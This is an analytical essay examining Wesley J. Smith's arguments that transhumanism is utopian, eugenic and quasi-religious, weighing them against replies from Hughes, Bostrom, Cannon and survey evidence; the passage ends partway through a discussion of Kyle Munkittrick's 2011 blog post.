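# Wesley J. Smith's critique of transhumanism as a utopian, eugenic and quasi-religious ideology

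## Wesley J. Smith, human exceptionalism and the transhumanists he opposes

Wesley J. Smith (born 1949) is an American lawyer and author who writes about bioethics. He practised law in California until 1985, then turned to consumer advocacy and wrote several books with the campaigner Ralph Nader on subjects such as insurance and airline safety. From the late 1990s he wrote mainly against assisted suicide, human cloning and animal rights. He is a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, which an article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society called a conservative think tank best known for championing "intelligent design", the claim that living things show the work of a designer. He chairs the institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism. Human exceptionalism, his central belief, is the view that every human being has equal and unique moral worth simply by being human.

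Since 2002 Smith has argued against transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its best-known advocates, set out its programme in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). Transhumanists believe applied science can improve human nature. They want enhancement technologies to be widely available, and they want adults to decide for their own bodies and parents normally to decide for their children-to-be. This might eventually produce "posthumans", beings with indefinite healthy lives and far greater intellects than any present person. Cosmetic surgery and Ritalin are also enhancements in a sense, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Humanity 2.0* notes that many such things are too ordinary to interest transhumanists, though genetic medicine is an exception.

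Transhumanists have never shared a single politics. James Hughes, a health-policy lecturer who became the movement's leading organiser, wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that it grew out of affluent American internet culture and was generally militant in its libertarianism. Hughes wanted a left-wing, "democratic" version, but Smith often treats him as speaking for the whole movement.

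### The texts, from 2002 to 2024

Smith's first substantial attack on transhumanism, "The Transhumanists", appeared in National Review on 20 September 2002. He called the philosophy "explicitly eugenic" and proposed a ban on altering human embryos with non-human DNA. Transhumanists read the article at once, and on a mailing list that many of them used, a member posting as nanowave (2002) reprinted it under the heading *humor*, with jokes between the paragraphs. Robert Bradbury (2002) took it more seriously in *Re: transhumanism gets a thrashing*. Smith had grouped transhumanism with animal rights and "personhood" bioethics as three ideologies that threaten human equality, and Bradbury thought almost the opposite was true. He also saw that the focus on embryos helped Smith's case, and that the debate would look different if it concerned adults who chose to modify themselves.

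In July 2004 Smith reused much of the wording in an essay for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, an organisation he advises. Both versions call Bostrom the founder of the movement, which fits poorly with Bostrom's own account of a movement that had developed gradually over two decades. By 2006 Smith was describing him more narrowly, and correctly, as a cofounder of the World Transhumanist Association.

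Smith's book *Consumer's Guide to a Brave New World* (2004) came out that autumn. It is mostly about cloning and stem cells. One of its seven chapters, the thirty-page "Will Humans Remain Human?", has a title directly related to transhumanism. In the introduction, Smith mentions "self-described 'transhumanists'" who want to take control of human evolution. He then gives James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, as an example of the same sort of thinking, without showing that Watson had any tie to the movement.

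Smith treats transhumanism more fully in the book, which the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler quotes at length in his review, *The Revolt Against Human Nature* (2005). In the quoted passages, Smith says that transhumanists embrace "extreme materialism and scientism". Materialism is the view that only the physical world exists, and scientism is the belief that science alone can settle how to live. Smith says the movement is organising "with the intensity of a religious revival", and he traces its ideas to older writers in bioethics, above all Joseph Fletcher, who had wanted to breed superior people decades earlier. He objects that transhumanists see no special meaning in human life itself and rank every creature by its measurable capacities, particularly its level of cognition.

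In *A review of Consumer's Guide to a Brave New World* (2005), Bill Muehlenberg saw transhumanism as the clearest sign that eugenics was returning. Smith later said, in the First Things post *Doubts About Transhumanism Transcend Political Ideology*, that the book had discussed the movement's eugenic potential. Yuval Levin, whose review now appears in the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* (2004), thought the book's ironic title recalled Smith's past as a colleague of Nader, and praised Smith for noticing that biotechnology's advocates treat science almost as a religion. The anonymous Publishers Weekly review, *A Consumer's Guide to a Brave New World*, called the book repetitious and said that others, notably the bioethicist Leon Kass, had made the case better. Kass chaired the President's Council on Bioethics at the time, and Smith is open about his debt to him.

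A hostile review of Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* (2005) followed in January. It first ran on Betterhumans, a transhumanist site, and the Center for Bioethics and Culture reprinted it. By then Smith had published every part of his case against transhumanism, namely that it is quasi-religious, eugenic and utopian, and that it endangers people with severe cognitive disabilities. His later texts add new targets and shift the emphasis.

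Smith's conference report "The Catman Cometh" ran in The Weekly Standard of 26 June 2006. In the following decade he wrote a run of pieces for First Things, a journal of religion and public life. In August 2011 he discussed a transhumanist blog post in *The Trouble With Transhumanism*, a title he had already used in 2006. *The Materialists' Rapture* (June 2013) compared the movement's hopes with a Christian doctrine of the last days, and *New-Time Religion* reported on a conference about religion and transhumanism in Piedmont, California. In 2018 the journal Religion & Liberty published *Transhumanism: A Religion for Postmodern Times*, his fullest comparison of transhumanism to a religion. In *The Impossibility of Christian Transhumanism*, Smith (2022) told Christians that they could not also hold the transhumanist creed. In an essay of September 2024, which Humanize republished as *Why Transhumanism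 Is Unrealistic and Immoral* (2024), he returned to ethics and to what a movement might permit itself in the fight against death.

### The people he argues against

"Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights", a symposium at Stanford Law School on 26–28 May 2006, brought together most of the transhumanists Smith opposes. His article *The Catman Cometh*, now on the Washington Examiner's site, takes its title from Dennis Avner, who had tattooed and surgically altered himself to look like a cat. Smith thought Avner was weird but harmless to anyone else. The symposium's speakers worried him more because they wanted changes that would pass to later generations.

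Hughes told the meeting that society should give up "human racism" and grant rights to persons rather than to humans. Smith objected that this would leave some humans out. Bostrom argued that discriminating against a mind because of what it is made of or how it came into existence is as wrong as discriminating by race, a principle that would cover artificial minds. Smith saw this as a second way of removing humanity as the basis for rights, though he answered it mainly with a joke about whether such beings would be "born, assembled, or hatched".

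George Dvorsky, deputy editor of Betterhumans, argued for "uplifting" animals to human levels of intelligence and for ending all suffering, including predation. Smith found this surreal. In a later First Things column, *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution*, he wrote that transhumanists generally favour uplift "if only to shatter human exceptionalism". But according to Smith's own report of Dvorsky's Stanford talk, the motive Dvorsky gave was to stop suffering.

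Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing at Cambridge, was the star of the event. He told the audience that a society that declines to make stopping ageing its top scientific priority is in effect killing the people the research would have saved, and that this research matters more than access to health care in Africa. Smith saw this as an obsession with defeating death, and held that people are born to die and should embrace the lives they have.

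Mohler's *Listening to the Transhumanists* again provides a check on Smith's report, because it quotes the speakers' own summaries from the conference programme. In his summary, De Grey claims a right "to live as long as they wish to", which is a little different from Smith's "right never to die". Dvorsky presents the duty to animals as a question before leaning towards yes. The differences are small, and a speaker may well go further in a talk than in a printed abstract.

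Smith is less reliable on who counts as a transhumanist. Susan Stryker and Nikki Sullivan, scholars of gender and the body, gave a paper on how people have used the idea of bodily integrity both for and against transsexual surgery and voluntary amputation. Smith admits in the magazine that he found it hard to tell exactly what they were saying. But in his shorter column for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, he includes permission for healthy people to have limbs removed among the things that "transhumanists proposed".

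Several other names recur in Smith's critique. Gregory Stock of UCLA, author of *Redesigning Humans*, predicted in *The Last Human* (2002) that genetic self-design could give us descendants who are no longer human in today's sense. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a Singularity, when technological progress becomes so fast that it transforms human life. He also expects immortality by 2045 through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Kyle Munkittrick wrote the 2011 blog post on how to tell when the transhuman future has arrived. Zoltan Istvan campaigned for president in 2016 in a bus built to look like a coffin.

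Smith also relies on writers who may not be transhumanists. He quotes the Princeton biologist Lee Silver on a distant future of immortal "mental beings", but does not call Silver a transhumanist. He presents the philosopher Gregory Pence as an enthusiast for cloning, again without the label, and the 2002 parodist had already asked whether Pence claimed it. Smith does call Yuval Noah Harari a "historian and transhumanist". His evidence is an interview in which Harari thinks it *likely* that humans will upgrade themselves into something like a divine being within two hundred years or so. Someone could make that forecast with dread, and Smith cites no statement in which Harari welcomes the prospect or accepts the label.

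### Human exceptionalism against personhood theory

Smith's particular disputes with transhumanists rest on a disagreement about why anyone has rights. In an essay for the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, *3 Emerging Fields That Threaten Human Equality*, he defines human exceptionalism as "the unique and equal dignity of man" together with the human obligation to act morally. He credits the idea to both Judeo-Christian moral philosophy and the Enlightenment. Personhood theory instead bases moral status on capacities such as self-awareness or reasoning. Under this theory, a being of any species that has these capacities is a person, and a human being who lacks them is not.

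His fullest argument against the theory is in the review of *Citizen Cyborg*. Smith says any list of qualifying capacities is subjective, so moral worth comes to depend on who has the power to choose the list, and universal rights disappear. By his account, Hughes assigns embryos, fetuses and people with profound cognitive disabilities to the status of "property" or "sentient property", with perhaps a right not to suffer needlessly. Smith argues that infants are not self-aware either, so they would "presumably" be classed the same way, and the theory would permit infanticide. It could also permit doctors to take organs from such humans, or experiment on them, for the benefit of persons. Smith adds that Hughes does not intend oppression.

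Smith is right to say "presumably" there, since he is inferring an implication, not reporting a claim. In the 2006 column he drops the qualifier and writes that the unborn, infants and the profoundly brain-injured "would all be excluded".

Smith is right that Hughes's definition of a person excludes newborns, but wrong to write as though Hughes had already drawn that conclusion. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) names two groups of humans who are not persons, fetuses and the brain-dead, and does not mention infants. But he borrows John Locke's definition of a person, a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and no newborn meets it. To count babies as persons, Hughes would need a further principle, such as a claim about their potential or a decision to draw the legal line at birth for safety's sake, and the essay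 contains none.

The evidence on brain injury is more mixed. American law treats brain death, the complete and permanent loss of brain function, as death, but a person with a profound brain injury is alive. Smith's column refers to people with brain injuries, while the published essay mentions only the brain-dead. However, Hughes's manuscript, *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism* (2004), opens with the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose husband wanted to end her tube feeding, and puts the word "alive" in quotation marks, although Schiavo was not brain-dead. The manuscript is also milder than the published essay in one place. It says that the interests of existing persons trump those of fetuses and the brain-dead, while the essay says that fetuses and the brain-dead have no interests.

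The phrase "human racism" started a separate argument. Smith's column explained it as Hughes's name for the belief that we all have equal moral status merely because we are human. Lincoln Cannon, a cofounder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, replied on 20 June 2006 in *The Trouble With Transhumanism ... Antagonists* that Hughes meant the belief that humans are the only potential persons of value. On that reading, the term condemns contempt for non-humans without lowering any human's moral status.

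Hughes's essay partly supports both Cannon and Smith. He complains that "human-racists" reject out of hand rights for non-humans such as great apes and cetaceans, which is Cannon's meaning. In the same paragraph he complains that they see fetuses and the brain-dead as vulnerable human beings facing slaughter, which is close to Smith's. Smith's own wording in "The Catman Cometh", that humans have a *unique* moral status flowing from their humanity, is fairer than the version in the column. Smith was also reporting a talk given two years after the essay, and Hughes may have put things differently in the talk.

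Cannon also objected that he knew of no transhumanist who wanted to kill brain-injured patients for their organs, and that many want technology to restore them. That is a good answer to a charge about intentions, but Smith's charge concerned what a rule would permit once people had adopted it. Cannon granted that most transhumanists, like most other people, do not regard all life as equal. He later added a note saying that Smith simply values the attention that "dishonest fear-mongering" brings. His only evidence was that Smith had not changed his mind after many corrections.

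Bostrom's paper offers the more careful defence. He lists Smith among the "bioconservatives", a transhumanist label for those who oppose using technology to alter human nature, but responds to the arguments of Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Bostrom separates dignity as moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which people have in different degrees. He argues that a posthuman could have both without reducing anyone else's dignity. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white peoples, and the people who already had it did not lose it. He sees no reason why adding posthumans should be different. He also remarks that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and we have not lost our dignity as a result.

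This works against one part of Smith's principle. Human exceptionalism combines a claim of equality, that all humans have full moral status, with a claim of uniqueness, that only humans have it. Bostrom attacks uniqueness. A society could reject uniqueness and keep equality by treating membership of the human species as sufficient but not necessary for full rights. Infants and the brain-injured would then keep their rights even if some other kind of being gained them. Smith fears the loss of equality, and Bostrom does not commit himself on that question. He treats fetuses, late-stage Alzheimer's patients and the brain-dead as borderline cases that should "perhaps be decided separately". Hughes applies a single test to everyone, so Smith's objection is much stronger against him than against Bostrom.

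Smith and Hughes both cite the history of slavery to support their views. Smith compares the category of "sentient property" with the dehumanisation of African-American slaves, and concludes that nobody should have to qualify for rights. Hughes says that the defenders of slavery called Africans incapable of equality, and that abolitionists won by insisting that Africans had the same capacities for thought and feeling. Abolitionists used both arguments, because both were true of the people they were defending. The arguments lead to different conclusions only for humans who lack those capacities, and the history of emancipation does little to settle those cases.

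### Danger without the technology

Smith does not believe that posthumans are coming. In 2006 he wrote that the necessary breakthroughs "will almost surely never come", and he has held that view since. In the 2024 essay he argues that flesh will wear out, since even machines of steel and titanium do, and that living cells are too intricate for anyone to rebuild. Yet he has never treated the movement as harmless. In *A Transhumanist Runs for President*, Smith (2020) writes that the danger lies in its utopianism and its "denigration of human exceptionalism", not in the Singularity.

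Smith reasons that uploading a mind would require a new invention, whereas hospitals and legislatures could decide that some patients do not count using the medicine they already have, if enough people accepted a different rule about who matters. In the 2006 column, he wrote that we will almost surely never become a posthuman society, but we could easily become a "post-sanctity-of-life culture". In *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs*, he makes the same distinction for conservative readers, dismissing most of the technology as fever dreams but warning that transhumanist values could displace Judeo-Christian principles.

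Smith was not always so relaxed about the science. In 2002 he wanted a law in place before the research arrived, and in the 2004 essay he described the brave new world as closing in "at mach speed". The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes between the technologies. Embryo screening exists, and in the Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay he notes that scientists had begun testing the gene-editing method CRISPR on human embryos. He rules out redesigned immortals and minds in computers, the most distant of the transhumanists' goals.

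It is less clear whether transhumanism is the source of the values Smith fears. As evidence, in 2006 he cited abortion after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, the destruction of embryos that carry a risk of adult cancer, and proposals by bioethicists to take organs from patients in a persistent vegetative state. His argument is helped by the fact that none of this needed posthuman technology, but he does not show that any of it depended on transhumanists. He says himself that personhood theory is widely accepted in mainstream bioethics, and his book traced the ideas to Fletcher, who wrote about them long before Hughes or Bostrom did.

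Smith cited two examples of transhumanism's direct influence, both from the U.S. federal government. A 2002 report from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department recommended spending billions on technologies to improve human performance. The National Institutes of Health also granted $773,000 to a law school in Cleveland for a two-year study of whether ethically acceptable rules could govern research on genetic enhancement. Smith thought the grant encouraged scientists to embrace the transhumanist dream, but such a study might equally recommend strict rules.

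## Is transhumanism a substitute religion?

In "New-Time Religion" (First Things, December 2014), Smith argued that people need more meaning than provable facts can supply, so if Judaism and Christianity fade in America, other creeds will replace them. Transhumanism fits that need well because it accepts the materialist view that death is the end but offers a way to escape death, with no God to thank or obey.

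Smith had drawn the comparison in detail three years earlier, in First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011). He wrote the post on 20 May, the day before the preacher Harold Camping had predicted Judgment Day would come. People were joking about Camping while the press covered Kurzweil's Singularity with respect. Smith listed eight similarities between the two beliefs and told transhumanists who laughed at Camping that they lived in a glass house. That is a fair reply to mockery whether or not either prediction is true.

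### The Rapture and the Singularity

Smith cut the list to five in "The Materialists' Rapture", a column he announced in June 2013 in the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *That New Time Transhumanism Religion*. Many evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture near the end of history, when Christ will take believers, living and dead, up to himself and give them immortal bodies. According to Smith, the Rapture and the Singularity both come at a specific moment, eventually lead to the defeat of death, open an age of peace, end suffering, and give people new bodies.

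The shared timing is the weakest of these similarities. Rapture believers expect a single moment, though Matthew's Gospel says nobody knows the day or the hour. Kurzweil gives a date but describes a process, not an instant. Transhumanists also disagree about whether to expect it. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) reported that most "Singularitarians", who centre their thinking on the event, expect it by 2050, but that only a minority of transhumanists agree. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), he described a survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank he and Bostrom founded. It drew more than 400 responses, and about one in three of those who supported transhumanism did not support Singularitarianism.

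The parallel about death is much stronger. In *Transhumanists*, Pellissier (2012) reported a poll of 818 people in which 80.4% named radical life extension among their top ambitions and 72.3% named immortality. But Christians expect God to abolish death, whereas engineers could only postpone it, since an uploaded mind would need a working computer. Smith came close to granting this in 2018, when he wrote that transhumanists promise "if not eternal life, then at least indefinite existence".

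Kurzweil does expect an age of peace and plenty, with an end to hunger, but other writers on the Singularity do not. Vernor Vinge, who introduced the idea, thought that machines more intelligent than humans would make the future unpredictable, and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis thinks catastrophe is more likely than paradise. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, noted that almost a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey expected technology to bring "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Christian accounts of the last days also include disasters, so the pessimists still resemble Christians, though not in the way Smith meant.

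Smith wrote in 2013 that banishing suffering was "the ultimate goal of transhumanism". By 2018 he had put the defeat of death first and greater intelligence second. Some transhumanists make suffering their main concern, as Dvorsky did at Stanford, but it is hard to see how ending it can be the movement's ultimate goal if Smith himself ranks two other goals above it.

The fifth parallel, between the glorified bodies of Christian teaching and Kurzweil's "non-biological bodies", holds for permanence, but Kurzweil's bodies would exist in virtual reality. Smith complained in 2018 that transhumanists think only the mind counts, whereas Christians, Jews and Muslims hold that body and soul both matter. If that is right, uploading is closer to giving up the body than to glorifying it.

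Smith adds that transhumanists hope to raise the dead. He reports that Bostrom plans to have his head frozen so that people in the future can revive him and upload his mind, and that Kurzweil is collecting his late father's letters and photographs to build a computer replica of him. People who arrange to be frozen generally hope that later doctors will be able to repair them, so freezing is more like a long wait for treatment than a resurrection. Kurzweil's plan is a better example of raising the dead, though he conceded that one could argue the replica "is not your father". Neither plan would help the billions of dead who left no frozen brain or personal records, whereas Christians expect God to raise them too.

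Hughes noticed two similarities between Singularitarian and religious belief. He wrote that most Singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation that they and other well-connected technologists will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. They also think that wars, bans and energy crises are unlikely to stop the process, much as believers in prophecy think that history will reach its end whatever people do. Hughes quotes a Wikipedia list of supposed differences, presumably written by a Singularitarian, which includes "no insider privilege" and an outcome that depends on human action. His own description of the subculture contradicts both. Because Hughes is a leading transhumanist, his account is better evidence for Smith's comparison than anything in Smith's column, but it applies to only one wing of the movement.

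Smith ends the column by citing the Letter to the Hebrews, which defines faith as the substance of things hoped for and the evidence of things not seen. He says that if transhumanist belief isn't religion, he doesn't know what is. This definition is too broad, because a researcher who expects to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease also hopes for something that nobody has seen. Smith was more careful in 2011, when he said that belief in the Singularity was faith "at least using that definition".

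### Comfort without repentance, and intelligence without love

In his 2018 essay in Religion & Liberty, Smith argued that transhumanists want the comforts of faith without having to follow dogma, ask for forgiveness or atone for sin. This distinguishes transhumanism from Christianity, but it also weakens the case for calling transhumanism a religion, because repentance and obligation are a large part of what makes Christianity one. Smith had already admitted in First Things that transhumanists have no liturgical worship and do not think that belief or behaviour decides anyone's eternal destiny. Some transhumanists do recognise duties, however. In his talk at Stanford, de Grey described research on ageing as a severe moral duty.

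The essay also depends on the claim that materialism leads to nihilism, which transhumanists relieve with hope. Denyse O'Leary, who shares Smith's worries about the movement, gave some evidence against this in *Should We Worry About Where Transhumanism Is Heading?* (Mind Matters, 2024), where she quoted atheists whose comments the journalist Andrew Sullivan had collected in 2010. One was glad that life would end someday, and another thought that fretting about death was as pointless as complaining about the gravitational constant. Some materialists evidently want no substitute for heaven, though Smith may still be right about those who become transhumanists.

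Smith's most original argument is about love. He remarked in a 2015 column for First Things that transhumanists revere intelligence as Christians extol love, and he developed the point in 2018. He argued that Christianity's highest ideal is love, which obliges believers to clothe the poor and visit the sick, while transhumanism's "highest virtue is intelligence". His example is Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who was investing $100 million in a brain implant and called intelligence "the most precious and powerful resource in existence". Smith says that in all the transhumanist literature he has read, he has seen little interest in increasing the capacity to love.

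Johnson's remark doesn't quite support this, because people use a resource for a purpose but admire a virtue for itself. Smith had also met counterexamples. In 2014 he reported on Terasem, which he called "a transhumanist church of sorts", and listed its four core beliefs: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. He set the last one aside because speakers at the conference had said so little about love or duties to others. The exception was the organiser, Hank Pellissier, who angrily told the audience that he had asked fellow transhumanists for used cell phones to send to Africa and received no replies.

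That story is only an anecdote, but Pellissier's poll gives Smith's impression some support. Brain enhancement was the most popular ambition, at 85.1%. Asked what was very important in the future world, 61.6% of respondents chose more personal freedom and 43.5% chose kinder people. But Smith has made his test almost impossible for a transhumanist to pass. He holds that love grows through spiritual discipline and not through any "mechanistic endeavor", so a proposal to make people more loving with a drug or an implant would not satisfy him.

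### Can a Christian be a transhumanist?

In 2022 Smith argued that nobody can be both a Christian and a transhumanist, as would follow if transhumanism were itself a religion. He was criticizing the Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members describe their work as taking part with God in the renewal of the world. Smith replied that transhumanists are materialists who expect people to achieve immortality, while Christians are theists who receive salvation from the mercy of God. He added that transhumanists reject the idea of sin, the need for divine forgiveness and the value of redemptive suffering. Smith accepts that a Christian may be a "technophile", but he considers a Christian transhumanist as impossible as a Christian Muslim.

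Cannon (2022), in *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism*, answered that God, sin, forgiveness and salvation are "orthogonal" to transhumanism, meaning that the movement takes no position on them and its members may believe what they like. He agreed with Smith that transhumanism is materialist, but said that many Christians are materialists too. He also pointed out that the apostle Paul prophesied the end of death without explaining how it would happen, so Christians cannot rule out a role for technology.

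Cannon had a Mormon form of Christianity in mind. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, Cannon (2015) explained that in Mormon scripture everything is material, including minds, and that God has a body, did not create matter and was once as we are now. Smith had heard Cannon call Mormonism a "materialist religion" at the 2014 conference and had reported it, yet in 2022 he treated "materialistic" and "theistic" as opposites without mentioning Mormonism. Still, the Mormon example will not persuade a Christian who holds to the historic creeds, in which God is not a physical being, and Cannon wrote that Mormons may not be Christian "by creed".

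Cannon also conceded that transhumanism is materialist, when he would have done better to deny it. A materialist movement takes a position on the God of the creeds, so belief in that God is not independent of it after all. But someone can favour using technology to overcome ageing and death without any view about whether the physical world is all there is. On that definition, Smith's Christian technophile and Cannon's Christian transhumanist differ mainly over death, which Cannon thinks people should work to abolish and Smith thinks is for God to defeat.

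Smith made a more modest claim in a June 2022 interview, which appears in Mind Matters' *Transhumanism as a Cool New Secular Religion*. He called Christian transhumanism a subset of a larger movement whose leading figures take an atheistic, or at least materialistic, approach. Several surveys bear on this claim about numbers.

### What transhumanists believe

| Survey | Sample | Secular or not religious | Christian |
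|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2007 (Hughes) | Drawn from about 5,000 members | About two-thirds | 8% |
| IEET readers, 2012 (Smith) | Percentages fit 167 replies | 70.7% | 10.8% |
| Terasem poll, 2012 (Pellissier) | 818 | 81.4% | 9.5% |

None of these was a random sample. Pellissier's helpers found respondents largely through their own followers on social media, and one editor declined to post a link partly because of doubts about the method. The figures also vary with the audience. Cannon, in *Transhumanism Is Not Atheism* (2014), cited a later IEET poll in which only about half of transhumanists were atheist or agnostic, and thought atheism was in steep decline among them. All these numbers are at least twelve years old, but they consistently indicate that most transhumanists of the time were not religious and that a substantial minority were. This supports what Smith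 said in the interview and counts against the word "impossible".

Smith (2012) offered the IEET readers' poll as a little more evidence that transhumanism is a religion. His reasoning seems to be that people without a faith are the ones who need a replacement. But he also dismissed some of the religious respondents because he considered a transhumanist Buddhist "an oxymoron". No survey result could count against his claim if he treats atheists as proof of it and excludes believers as not real transhumanists. A better test would be to ask members whether transhumanism gives them a purpose, a community or comfort about death, but these polls mostly covered what people believed and wanted.

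For some people, transhumanism clearly is a substitute religion. Terasem's members meet to share art, poetry and music and to do yoga, and its representative, Jason Xu, told a 2014 conference on religion and transhumanism that rituals protect people who reject God from "nihilism and secular pessimism". This strongly supports Smith's view. But a conference on that subject was likely to attract people who treat transhumanism as a religion, and Xu also said that a member could be a Catholic or an Orthodox Jew, so Terasem need not replace a member's existing religion.

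Most members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association already have a religion. The group reported 120 members at the end of 2010, of whom 77% were theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). It had 481 by the end of 2013, though only 66 answered its 2014 survey. In a 2006 document that Hughes quotes, the group drew parallels between the Singularity and the Millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ. One was that people may themselves help to bring about the resurrection. The group recommends transhumanism by pointing to the kind of religious likeness that Smith uses to discredit it.

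### What the resemblance can prove

Secular transhumanists have long admitted part of the charge. Smith says that they used to repudiate any suggestion that their movement was a religion or a substitute for one. But Bostrom (1998) circulated a draft answer to that question on a mailing list, written by Henri Kluytmans, who said that transhumanism was not a religion but seemed to "fill the same niche in our mind". Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, agreed that transhumanists want some of the same things as believers, such as infinite being and infinite bliss, but thought they differ in meaning to get them through science and technology. That difference is important because people can see when a technology fails to do what was promised.

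Several scholars go further. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of religion, calls the movement a secular faith in which human beings are to bring about the end of history by their own efforts. Michael Sherbert's dissertation, *Transhumanism: A Religion Without Religion* (2024), describes it as Christian ideology that has survived in secular and scientific form. Hughes accepts much of this history but starts it earlier. The hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* sought immortality, and a Buddhist prophecy promises lives of 80,000 years. If people in many cultures have wanted to escape death, transhumanists and Christians may resemble each other because they share that wish, not because one copied the other.

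Whichever history is right, whether anyone will stop ageing or upload a mind depends on biology and computing, and a person can come to a true belief for emotional reasons. Smith is a Christian, so he is badly placed to object to something merely for being a religion. His real complaint is that transhumanists have put their hope in the wrong thing. In *Transhumanists' Futile Quest for Eternal Life*, Smith (2023) wrote that people lack the power to invent eternal life "no matter how technologically advanced we become", and that it will be found in a Kingdom that is not of this world.

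He therefore holds the two hopes to different standards. In 2024 he judged transhumanism on physical grounds, with an argument about flesh and cells, but he does not ask for physical evidence of the Kingdom. One reasonable defence is that a transhumanist makes a prediction about the physical world, so physical facts can count against it, while a Christian hopes for an act of God that no laboratory could test. But this defence undermines Smith's argument from Hebrews. If evidence about cells can refute the transhumanist's hope, then that hope is a forecast, perhaps a very bad one, and it differs from religious faith in the same respect in which he said they were alike.

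The resemblance to religion does give a reason for suspicion. Kurzweil predicts what he badly wants, and he is trying to stay alive until it comes. A forecast that promises to save the forecaster's own life deserves close checking, and the religious parallel is a reminder of how often people have believed such promises. But checking the forecast still requires evidence about the technology.

Smith's argument that transhumanism is harmful also needs support beyond the claim that it is a religion. At the end of "New-Time Religion" he says the danger is that transhumanists reject equal human worth. A bioethicist with no interest in immortality could also reject equal worth, and a Mormon transhumanist who hopes to help raise the dead could accept it.

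## Is transhumanism eugenic, and would its utopian aims lead to coercion?

Smith's oldest charge against transhumanists is that they are eugenicists. In the 2002 National Review article, which nanowave's parody quotes at length, he called transhumanism "a nascent and explicitly eugenic philosophy" whose aim is to take control of human evolution through gene modification. He used nearly the same sentence in his 2004 essay for the Center for Bioethics and Culture. The word "explicitly" is hard to justify, because Smith quoted no transhumanist who described the programme as eugenic. He did quote Hughes on "mixing species boundaries" and report that Stock expected posthumans to become too diverse to reproduce without artificial help.

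The article opened with animals carrying genes from other species, such as goats whose milk contained spider silk. It ended with the proposed ban on putting non-human DNA into human embryos. At the time, the House had passed a total ban on cloning, but the Senate could not pass even a moratorium. Smith wanted a narrower law that few people would oppose. He thought it would prove that lawmakers could set a limit before the science arrived, and would affirm that human life has value "simply and merely because it is human".

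### What Smith means by eugenics

People use the word "eugenics" in at least three senses. It can mean state control of breeding, as when governments sterilised people they considered unfit. It can mean parental choice, as when a couple freely select or alter an embryo to get a child with particular traits. It can also mean the attitude that human lives can be ranked by their qualities, which people can hold without any breeding programme.

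In 2002 Smith mostly used "eugenics" to mean parental choice. He complained that transhumanists claim a right to "control the destiny of their genes" by designing their offspring, a right that individuals would hold. nanowave replied that dictionaries define eugenics as improvement by selective breeding, and asked when anyone on the mailing list had last told another member whom to breed with. That reply is a good answer to an accusation of state control, which Smith hadn't made.

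In an interview in the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Stem cell hysteria* (2005), Smith called the engineering of children "a new eugenics project" and named James Watson as a supporter. He said that human cloning was the essential step towards it and that the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk had learned to clone human embryos reliably, but Hwang had faked the work. Smith was right that someone would try to engineer children, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, did not need cloning to do it.

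In his 2006 column, Smith uses "eugenics thinking" to refer to the ranking of human lives rather than selective breeding. The phrase follows his warning about what personhood theory could mean for infants and brain-injured patients. By 2024 he was listing "the eugenics movement" alongside the Holocaust and the Gulags, which brings to mind state atrocities.

Smith has a reason for applying the word "eugenic" to different practices. In 2002 he argued that if people come to see the human race as another animal herd, they will see no objection to improving it as farmers improve pigs and cows. On this view, designing children follows from ranking lives. But parents can want a healthy child without thinking that a sick child matters less, and most parents do. Smith's shifting use of the word is also a problem for readers, because "eugenic" recalls forced sterilisation even when the evidence is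 about couples making their own decisions.

### Kyle Munkittrick's signs of a transhuman age

Smith's claim that transhumanists want state control of reproduction draws heavily on one blog post, Munkittrick's *When Will We Be Transhuman?* (2011), which listed seven conditions for saying that transhumanism had arrived. Munkittrick considered each condition necessary and only the whole set sufficient, and guessed that meeting them all would take about two centuries.

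Four of the conditions concern technology: artificial limbs that people prefer to natural ones, drugs or implants that improve the mind, AI advisers for everyday life, and an average lifespan above 120. None of these compels anyone, although a worker whose colleagues all take a stimulant may feel some pressure to take it too. Another condition, "My Body, My Choice", is the opposite of compulsion because it would legally protect abortion, assisted suicide, voluntary amputation and body modification, with technology and "one's own discretion" as the only limits on how people alter themselves. The last condition would base rights on degrees of personhood.

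The trouble is in "Responsible Reproduction", where Munkittrick complained that anyone with the right organs can "accidentally spawn a whelp" and then all but abandon it. He expected birth control to improve and people who choose to have children to use assisted reproduction. Genetic modification, health screening and eventually synthetic wombs would allow "the child with the best possibility of a good life to be born". He added that parental licensing "may be part of the process".

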